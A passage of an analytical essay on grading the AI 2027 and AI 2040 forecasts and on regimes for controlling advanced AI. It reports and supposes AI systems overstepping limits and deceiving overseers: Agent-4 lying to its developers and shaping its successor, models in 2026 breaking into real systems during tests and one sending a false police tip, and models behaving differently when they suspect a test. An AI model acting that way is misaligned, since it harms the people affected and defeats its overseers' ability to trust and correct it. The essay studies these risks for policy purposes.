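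*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent tally by someone who works on AI in Hamburg, is more favourable. It splits the story into 53 predictions and counts 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The first three groups make up 51 percent of all the predictions, but 87 percent of the 31 with a clear verdict. Only 26 percent of all the predictions are confirmed. That figure is the safest to quote because an "on track" prediction can still fail, although it will rise as more dates pass. The tracker also finds that predictions about security and governance are running ahead of those about AI ability.

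All of these grades cover the easier part of the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues warned from the start that their forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and the theft, the takeoff and the choice between the two endings all come later. A reader commented under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that claims about whether a model is aligned also can't be graded the way revenue can, at least until something goes badly wrong.

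### Turning a story into dated questions

Many of these disputes about grading arise because other people decided later what a story had predicted. An author can prevent this by writing the questions at the same time as the story. In a 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed this combination for governments. Planners write several contrasting scenarios, identify early signs that the world is heading towards each one, and turn those signs into groups of precise questions. Forecasters then give probabilities for the answers. Changes in these probabilities show which scenario is becoming more likely, and the results later show how good the forecasts were.

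For *AI 2027*, some of the questions might look like this:

| Event in the story | Dated question |
|---|---|
| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026 | Will two major news organisations report such a protest, of at least that size, by 31 December 2026? |
| Beijing nationalises AI research from mid-2026 | Will the Chinese state own more than half of DeepSeek by 30 June 2027? |
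| China steals Agent-2 in February 2027 | Will the US government publicly accuse China of stealing a leading model by 31 December 2027? |

Each question captures the story's prediction imperfectly. The state could control DeepSeek without owning it, and an unannounced theft would be counted as no theft. Asking several questions about the same event reduces this problem. Giving the theft a later deadline than the story does also helps separate errors about whether it happens from errors about when.

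The author then has to give probabilities. If the protest doesn't happen, a 40 percent forecast has a squared error of 0.16 and a 90 percent forecast has a squared error of 0.81. Without probabilities, a failed prediction counts equally against an author who was nearly certain and one who was guessing.

It also helps to choose questions whose answers would change people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute developed "conditional trees" for this purpose and published a test of them in 2024. Researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and asked which events in the next few years would most change their estimate of the risk from AI. The interviews produced 75 questions, which tended to be more informative than those already on a popular forecasting site.

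One simple way to measure how informative a question is would be to calculate how much its answer would change a forecast on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives AI catastrophe a 20 percent chance. The forecaster also sees a 30 percent chance that an AI company will catch its own model sabotaging safety research by 2028, and would raise the catastrophe estimate to 40 percent if that happened. To be consistent, the forecaster must lower the estimate to about 11 percent if it doesn't happen, because 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 11.4 = 20. The average change is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 8.6, or 12 percentage points. A question about a benchmark score that is equally likely to move the estimate to 22 or 18 percent would change it by only 2 points on average, though it is much easier to settle.

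Many of the numbers in *AI 2027* are closer to the benchmark question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, so the actual scores help distinguish between the two views to some extent. But Epoch AI notes that someone can expect human-level AI later because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, and a high score would not change that person's mind.

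Authors who did not write questions in advance can still set the grading rules before the remaining evidence arrives. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, does this by listing what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that freely available models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade.

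### Stories that change what happens

Even precise questions can give a misleading score if people read the story and act on it. A prediction may come true partly because somebody made it, or fail because it led people to prevent the outcome.

Szilard read *The World Set Free* in 1932. In 1933, the year Wells's fictional scientist makes his discovery, Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He later said he knew what it would mean because he had read Wells, and he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1939, fearing that Germany would build a bomb, he helped write the letter from Albert Einstein that led President Roosevelt to set up a committee on uranium.

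Wells deserves slightly less credit for his forecast because his novel helped to alarm one of the people who started the American bomb project. Atomic bombs would probably still have come without the novel, though perhaps not by 1945. The chemists in Berlin who discovered nuclear fission in 1938 were not following Wells, and physicists in Britain worked out separately in 1940 that a bomb was practical.

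The AI Futures Project's latest forecast could fail for the opposite reason. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues predicted that an AI system able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In the same post, they said it was incredibly urgent to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI. If companies took this advice, the system would arrive later and the forecast would look wrong. Lifland and colleagues therefore made the forecast conditional on no "substantial deliberate slowdown".

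The condition is reasonable, but if the system hasn't arrived by 2028, they could use any delay at any company as an excuse. They could prevent this by defining a substantial slowdown in advance, for instance as a halt of at least six months by all the leading American developers, and by forecasting how likely it is. If they gave such a halt a 20 percent chance, and gave the system a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2027 without one and a 5 percent chance with one, its overall chance would be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 49 percent. That forecast could be scored whether or not anyone listened.

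Authors also can't control which part of a story moves their readers. JD Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he didn't know whether the United States could pause AI development, because China might not. The same fear drives OpenBrain to press on in the story's race ending, though Vance could easily have had it before he read the story.

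## What the scenarios show about controlling advanced AI

Vance's doubt about pausing concerned China, but controlling advanced AI involves three questions: whether people can keep an AI system to the aims they give it, whether a government can make AI companies obey its rules, and whether rival states can hold each other to limits. A good answer to one doesn't settle the others. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, for example, the engineers make superintelligence obedient, which leaves a committee able to rule the world permanently.

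Both scenarios simply assume some of the answers and give arguments for others.

| Question | What the scenarios assume | What they argue for |
|---|---|---|
| Can people keep an AI system to their aims? | In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, a few months of work are enough. In *AI 2040*, AI systems as able as human geniuses do useful safety research under guard. | Racing leaves too little time to find hidden faults, so more time and more researchers would help. |
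| Can a government govern AI companies? | In *AI 2040*, the US president chooses well and gets his way. | If research is public, outsiders can catch the mistakes of companies and regulators. |
| Can rival states hold each other to limits? | The equipment for checking is ready in time, and neither side wrecks the deal early. | China would accept an enforced tie, and inspectors can count chips. |

*A short summary of AI 2040* expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies, but it doesn't pursue the problem because it assumes a president under whom America acts in everyone's best interests.

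### The decisions that separate AI 2027's endings

Both endings of *AI 2027* begin after OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 has deceived them and the news leaks. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to slow down. The choice is hard because the evidence is frightening but inconclusive, China is only months behind, and the people deciding would themselves lose power by slowing down.

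In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 and has it retrained until the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then designs its successor to serve Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who prove that it has been lying. OpenBrain shuts it down, returns to an older, less capable system, and builds new ones whose reasoning humans can read. Meanwhile, the president takes computing power from OpenBrain's American rivals, raising OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent and protecting its lead over China.

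Four decisions therefore separate the endings: stopping on uncertain evidence, letting outsiders inspect the AI, accepting a less capable AI, and using state power to make the delay feasible. Stopping matters most, because once Agent-4 has designed its successor, the humans' decisions no longer change the outcome.

These decisions save humanity only because the repair succeeds within about half a year. *AI 202X*, a later response to the scenario, quotes the original authors' warning that the slowdown ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". In the interview Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo said that a few months would probably not be enough, because developers may have to stop and start again several times on the way to superintelligence. If he is right, a real committee could make all four decisions correctly and still fail.

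The leading company might also have less time. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American rivals trail OpenBrain by only one month, which is closer to the real gap in 2026. A company with a one-month lead can't pause for six months without being overtaken, unless the government stops its rivals too. Even if the government halted all the American companies, China would still be competing, which is the problem *AI 2040* sets out to solve.

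### Buying time

Larsen told Axios that Plan A would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". In the story, large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029, and the two governments then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities.

Kokotajlo's main argument for delay is that some failures stay hidden. A capable system with the wrong aims may behave well until it no longer needs to, so developers can't rely on testing to reveal the fault as car makers can with a crash test. He doubts that human researchers alone would solve alignment even in ten years. Plan A relies on AI systems that are as able as top human researchers, perhaps a billion of them, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person. They help only if their work is honest. *Plan A by AI 2040* describes guards and monitors to check this, and later lie detectors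 for AI systems, which become reliable in 2037 in the story. Nobody knows whether such a detector is possible, but the plan allows the pause to continue until alignment is solved.

No government limits the pace of AI development today. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, argues that the US government could start doing so with almost no preparation. The government could order companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers, which would leave none for training better models. A looser rule might reserve 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving 5 percent for making AI more capable. Another rule would bar companies from using a model in AI research until nine months after they finished training it.

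The project's preferred rule is a cap on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, for example 1 percent a month. In the project's illustration, three companies go from automating programming to surpassing top experts over 18 months. If each ran a 1 percent risk every month, independently of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

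1 − 0.99⁵⁴ = 42 percent.

This is close to the project's figure of around 40 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The project calls such a threshold "enormously high", since US aviation rules allow only about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

A monthly cap also doesn't limit the total risk. If the rules stretched development from 18 months to three years and companies used their full allowance each month, the chance of catastrophe would rise to 66 percent. A regulator would need to lower the cap as development slowed, or set a limit for the whole period.

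### Opening the research

Under Plan A, nearly all research on making AI more capable becomes public at once, though the trained models stay secret. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of the project's supplements, compares this with three alternatives.

| Option | Who sees the research | Estimated share of algorithms that leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | About 67 percent |
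| Filtered transparency | US and Chinese auditors, with edited reports for the public | About 47 percent |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site | About 14 percent |
| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | None, as there are no new ones |

The project recommends the leakiest option because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. An official who wants to know whether a new system is safe must currently ask the company's staff, who have a stake in the answer. If research were public, rivals, academics and courts could check the company's case. Openness would also give companies less reason to race, since a company gains little from a discovery that its competitors see immediately. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written after months of trying to inform the public about the risk of losing control, argues that transparency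 would make rules much easier to write and enforce.

The leak estimates are very rough, and the authors say they are not security experts. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post raised the more basic objection that if researchers share everything, somebody may publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Counting chips in giant data centres would then achieve little. An author replied that banning researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The plan tries to slow the discovery of new algorithms, but the objection still has force because sharing research makes the checks on chips less useful over time.

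AI companies today keep most of their best research secret. The closest they come to openness is giving access to a few outside evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees' and could publish reports, subject to narrow redactions by the company. This arrangement is closer to the filtered option than to the one the project wants.

### Checking 99 percent of the computing power

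According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the interview, Kokotajlo argues that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres whose owners could declare them. He estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that later equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre.

Sources disagree about how close this equipment is to being ready. Alexander says in *Introducing Plan A* that it would take one to two years. Friedman points to the project's own assessment, which lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the field in mid-2026. It was published by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds such equipment and so has an interest in its success. Amodo was working on a pilot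 system for one rack of chips, and another company, Lucid Computing, was running tests in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. Going from one rack to nearly all the world's AI chips by 2029 would be very fast.

Governments could begin verifying AI agreements without new monitoring equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if governments let them in. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who can question staff, read records and work on site would make a forbidden training run very hard to hide. That seems right when a country is honestly trying to enforce rules within its own borders. Between rival countries, inspectors with that much access could also spy, so the new equipment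 is valuable mainly because it would reveal less. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, also finds workable approaches, but warns of severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons.

Uncounted chips matter less as the declared stock grows. If a country hides 1.5 percent of the chips and the declared stock then grows a hundredfold, the hidden share falls to about 0.015 percent. A secret project could hardly keep up, but it could still be dangerous, and under full openness it would get about two thirds of the new algorithms without having to develop them.

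### Spreading the technology and being able to destroy it

Plan A lets other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, so that no chief executive or president has sole control of a large number of genius-level AIs. Kokotajlo says slower progress and open research would achieve this without a separate programme. This part of the plan is also the closest to being true already, since several American companies are nearly level and the best Chinese ones are some months behind.

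The drawback is that if the deal failed, more projects could start a takeoff, and with far more computing power. Tom Davidson quantifies this risk in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. In the story, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a takeoff about five times as fast. The two tenfold increases by 2033 would make it 25 times as fast (5²), and the four by 2040 would make it about 600 times as fast (5⁴). A takeoff that would have lasted a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

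Plan A would enforce the deal by having each side keep its data centres where the other can destroy them. Davidson's strongest objection is that governments might not carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from striking first. Under Plan A, a country punishes cheating by striking first, so the same fear would stop it from enforcing the deal. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres only by losing its own. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would be most of the physical economy. The chips each country holds in reserve would then leave China with about a tenth of America's computing power, down from about half.

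Davidson concludes that governments should instead start by freezing the number of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. They could add chips later if that proved safer, whereas nobody would want to tear down thousands of finished data centres. But better algorithms leak more easily than chips do, and may produce systems that are harder to understand. *A short summary of AI 2040* reports that Larsen accepts that building more data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious danger and both the checks and the threat of destruction are reliable. Since nobody has tested the checks or the threat, Davidson's order seems safer.

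| Part of the regime | What exists in late 2026 | What the story adds |
|---|---|---|
| Buying time | Short voluntary delays by one company | A ceiling on AI ability that the US and China enforce |
| Open research | Evaluators inside a few companies | Almost all research public at once |
| Checks on chips | Small pilots, and inspectors who could start if governments admitted them | Monitoring of about 99 percent of computing power |
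| Spread | Several leading companies, with China months behind | Dozens of companies at the same level |
| Destructible data centres | Nothing | Each side's new data centres within the other's reach |

### Would governments accept the deal and keep it?

Friedman's main objection is that the plan relies on a shared fear of losing control of AI to produce a deal, though two governments may both have that fear and still disagree about who keeps the lead. Inspections can show whether China has broken a rule, but they can't give China a reason to keep accepting the rule as its position changes. Friedman adds that the plan gives each country the other's strengths. In the plan, America can suddenly direct its private companies as Beijing can, although Congress, the courts and the states all have a say, and China suddenly becomes open to independent auditors.

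TheZvi replies that political action often looks hopelessly naive until the reasons for it become compelling, and that Washington's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. That reaction shows that governments can move quickly when alarmed, but it doesn't answer Friedman's point about the bargain, because an alarmed government may decide to race harder.

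*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A explains how each side would watch the other and how it could destroy the other's data centres, but says almost nothing about how they would settle a dispute before that point. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. American regulators want a ban, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents shout and threaten until Xi gives way. The essay asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, but whether someone has violated an AI agreement might be a matter of opinion among experts who often disagree.

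One author replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better procedure, and still thought the loose version was better than no deal. That may be true, but a leader who signed it would be exchanging an uncertain danger for a definite one. Of the serious objections, this one looks the easiest to fix, since trade agreements have had dispute panels and graduated penalties for decades. Someone would still have to design a panel that neither superpower could dominate and both would obey.

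The same essay argues that China probably wouldn't feel it needed the deal, given its strength in batteries, robots and electricity. The author replied that if China caught up, America would have more reason to want one. That is sensible, but it means each country wants a deal most when the other wants it least, which is Friedman's point.

The essay also objects to Plan A's surveillance. The plan would let companies run AI with no record of customers' conversations on the equivalent of at most 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips worldwide. Up to a million times as much computing, the equivalent of 100 billion chips, could run without that protection. In a society where people consult AI about business, medicine and politics, governments would have the means to watch nearly everything. The reply's author argued that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives in which companies or countries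 race, and said the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private use. If so, the plan could have included a much larger allowance for it.

Richard Ngo objects to the "optimistic forecast" format and also thinks the scenario gives China the wrong role. He expects AI to frighten leaders first through its effects at home, with Republicans fearing censorship by AI companies, Democrats fearing the companies' owners, and the Chinese Communist Party fearing loss of control over its population. Both governments might then slow down for their own reasons, whereas treating a race as inevitable could help cause one. A treaty built on existing domestic rules would also be sturdier than one that two leaders imposed from above.

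TheZvi thinks a scenario that played down the rivalry would have had no credibility in Washington. The project has since moved towards Ngo's view. Its August proposals start with American rules, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models and so would also slow down.

Ngo also expects a slower takeoff. AI systems have passed many tests without transforming the world as people would once have predicted from the scores, and he thinks it may take 10 to 20 years for control of AI to matter as much as control of the American or Chinese military does now. Kokotajlo answered that speeding up AI research inside the companies is already a real-world effect, and probably the most important one. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed supports his point. It doesn't show that faster research will soon give anyone decisive power, which is what Ngo doubts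 most.

*What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay drafted with the help of AI systems, focuses on the people who interpret the monitoring data. They have to decide, for example, whether a discrepancy in the chip count is a clerical error or a secret project. In Plan A's own failure scenarios, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to companies or a leader talks himself into racing. The essay argues that incentives can deter deliberate cheating but can't stop people from reading ambiguous evidence in the way that suits them, so character still matters even if the threat of destruction makes cheating unprofitable.

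This is a good diagnosis, and it agrees with Kokotajlo, who ranks mistakenly approving an unsafe system as the most likely failure. The essay's remedy is much weaker, because it relies on officials committing to truthfulness, responsibility and repairing the harm they do, without saying what happens to those who don't. Publishing the evidence, so that outsiders can contradict a self-serving regulator, seems more likely to help, and Plan A already includes this.

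### The case that control is ordinary regulation

All these critics accept that something like superintelligence could arrive and escape control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this possibility is the wrong basis for policy. Their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because people and organisations adapt slowly.

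Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's intelligence from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. People decide how much power to hand over, and a business will rarely put a system in charge of anything important until it has proved reliable in smaller jobs. Control then becomes a familiar task, because engineers and regulators already use audits, monitoring and fail-safes for other dangerous machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect overseeing AI to become a large part of human work. They also expect reckless competition to be a problem within particular industries, which existing regulators can handle one industry at a time. Driverless car companies with poor safety records, for example, have tended to drop out.

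They therefore oppose measures like those in *AI 2040*. They would rather make society resilient, with better defences against misuse and many organisations able to respond. They argue that restricting the technology to a few approved parties would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Plan A partly addresses this objection by spreading AI among dozens of companies, but it also bans the free release of the best models and gives two governments control of the chip supply.

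The two camps disagree less than they appear to. In a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025, members of both agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people do, but that a system that capable would not be one if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that a secret takeoff would be bad. They disagree mainly about whether such a system is coming soon and how much it could do. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom TheZvi quotes, describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who don't. TheZvi says that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A.

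Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best for AI that companies sell to hospitals, banks and airlines, because those customers can demand proof. It works less well when a developer uses its newest model for its own research, which is where control fails in *AI 2027*. The developer then has no customer to convince and often no regulator watching, and if it is racing competitors, it has a reason to trust the model early.

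### The premises and the events of 2026

At the end of 2026, it was still an open question whether people could keep AI systems to human aims. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

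Both sides can use this review. It fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that today's systems are manageable. But if systems are safe only because their abilities are limited, that safety disappears as they become more capable, and the committee in *AI 2027* has to make its choice in that situation.

The year's incidents are also mixed evidence, because they support the premise that developers can't yet rely on their systems to stay within bounds but are little help in judging whether AIs would plot in secret. Between July and September Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that the systems were real, and found no attempt to hide their actions. Meta and Google confirmed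 similar break-ins. These models overstepped limits while doing their assigned tasks, whereas Agent-4 conceals aims of its own.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute suggests that a model's answers to questions can be a poor guide to how it will act. After Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, the institute replayed the situation. Telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

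Detection was slow in at least one case. *Fortune* reported in October that a Claude model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website in July, and that the police complained that it took two months to detect and report. No inspectors were looking for it, and the tip did little harm. But Davidson thinks a delay of even a few days could make Plan A fail in the 2030s.

*AI 2040* also assumes that whoever leads the race will not slow down alone, as the AI Futures Project says in the introduction. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable. The assumption was therefore too strong, but this voluntary slowdown is small. The project recommends waiting nine months rather than 14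 days, and its forecasters calculated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. This resembles Plan A's rising ceiling, except that companies rather than governments would agree on the limits. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Within a week, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that this measure would miss much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. The governments in *AI 2040* would also need to agree with China on how to measure ability, despite much greater suspicion than exists between the companies.

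In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international tools for pacing AI development. But governments' approaches were diverging. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes voluntary, security-focused measures in the US, a 16-month delay to European rules for high-risk AI, and Chinese plans for separate international institutions. Nothing in that record suggests an international deal by 2029, so the domestic route is more important.

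Congress had three major proposals before it in early December, according to *Transformer*, a publication on AI policy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, which no American agency can now do routinely. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That would not have stopped Agent-4, because it does its damage inside OpenBrain. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to the project's August proposals, because it would place government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast AI ability grows. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it this month, those measures would start in June 2028, six months before Kokotajlo's median date for AI systems to take over AI research.
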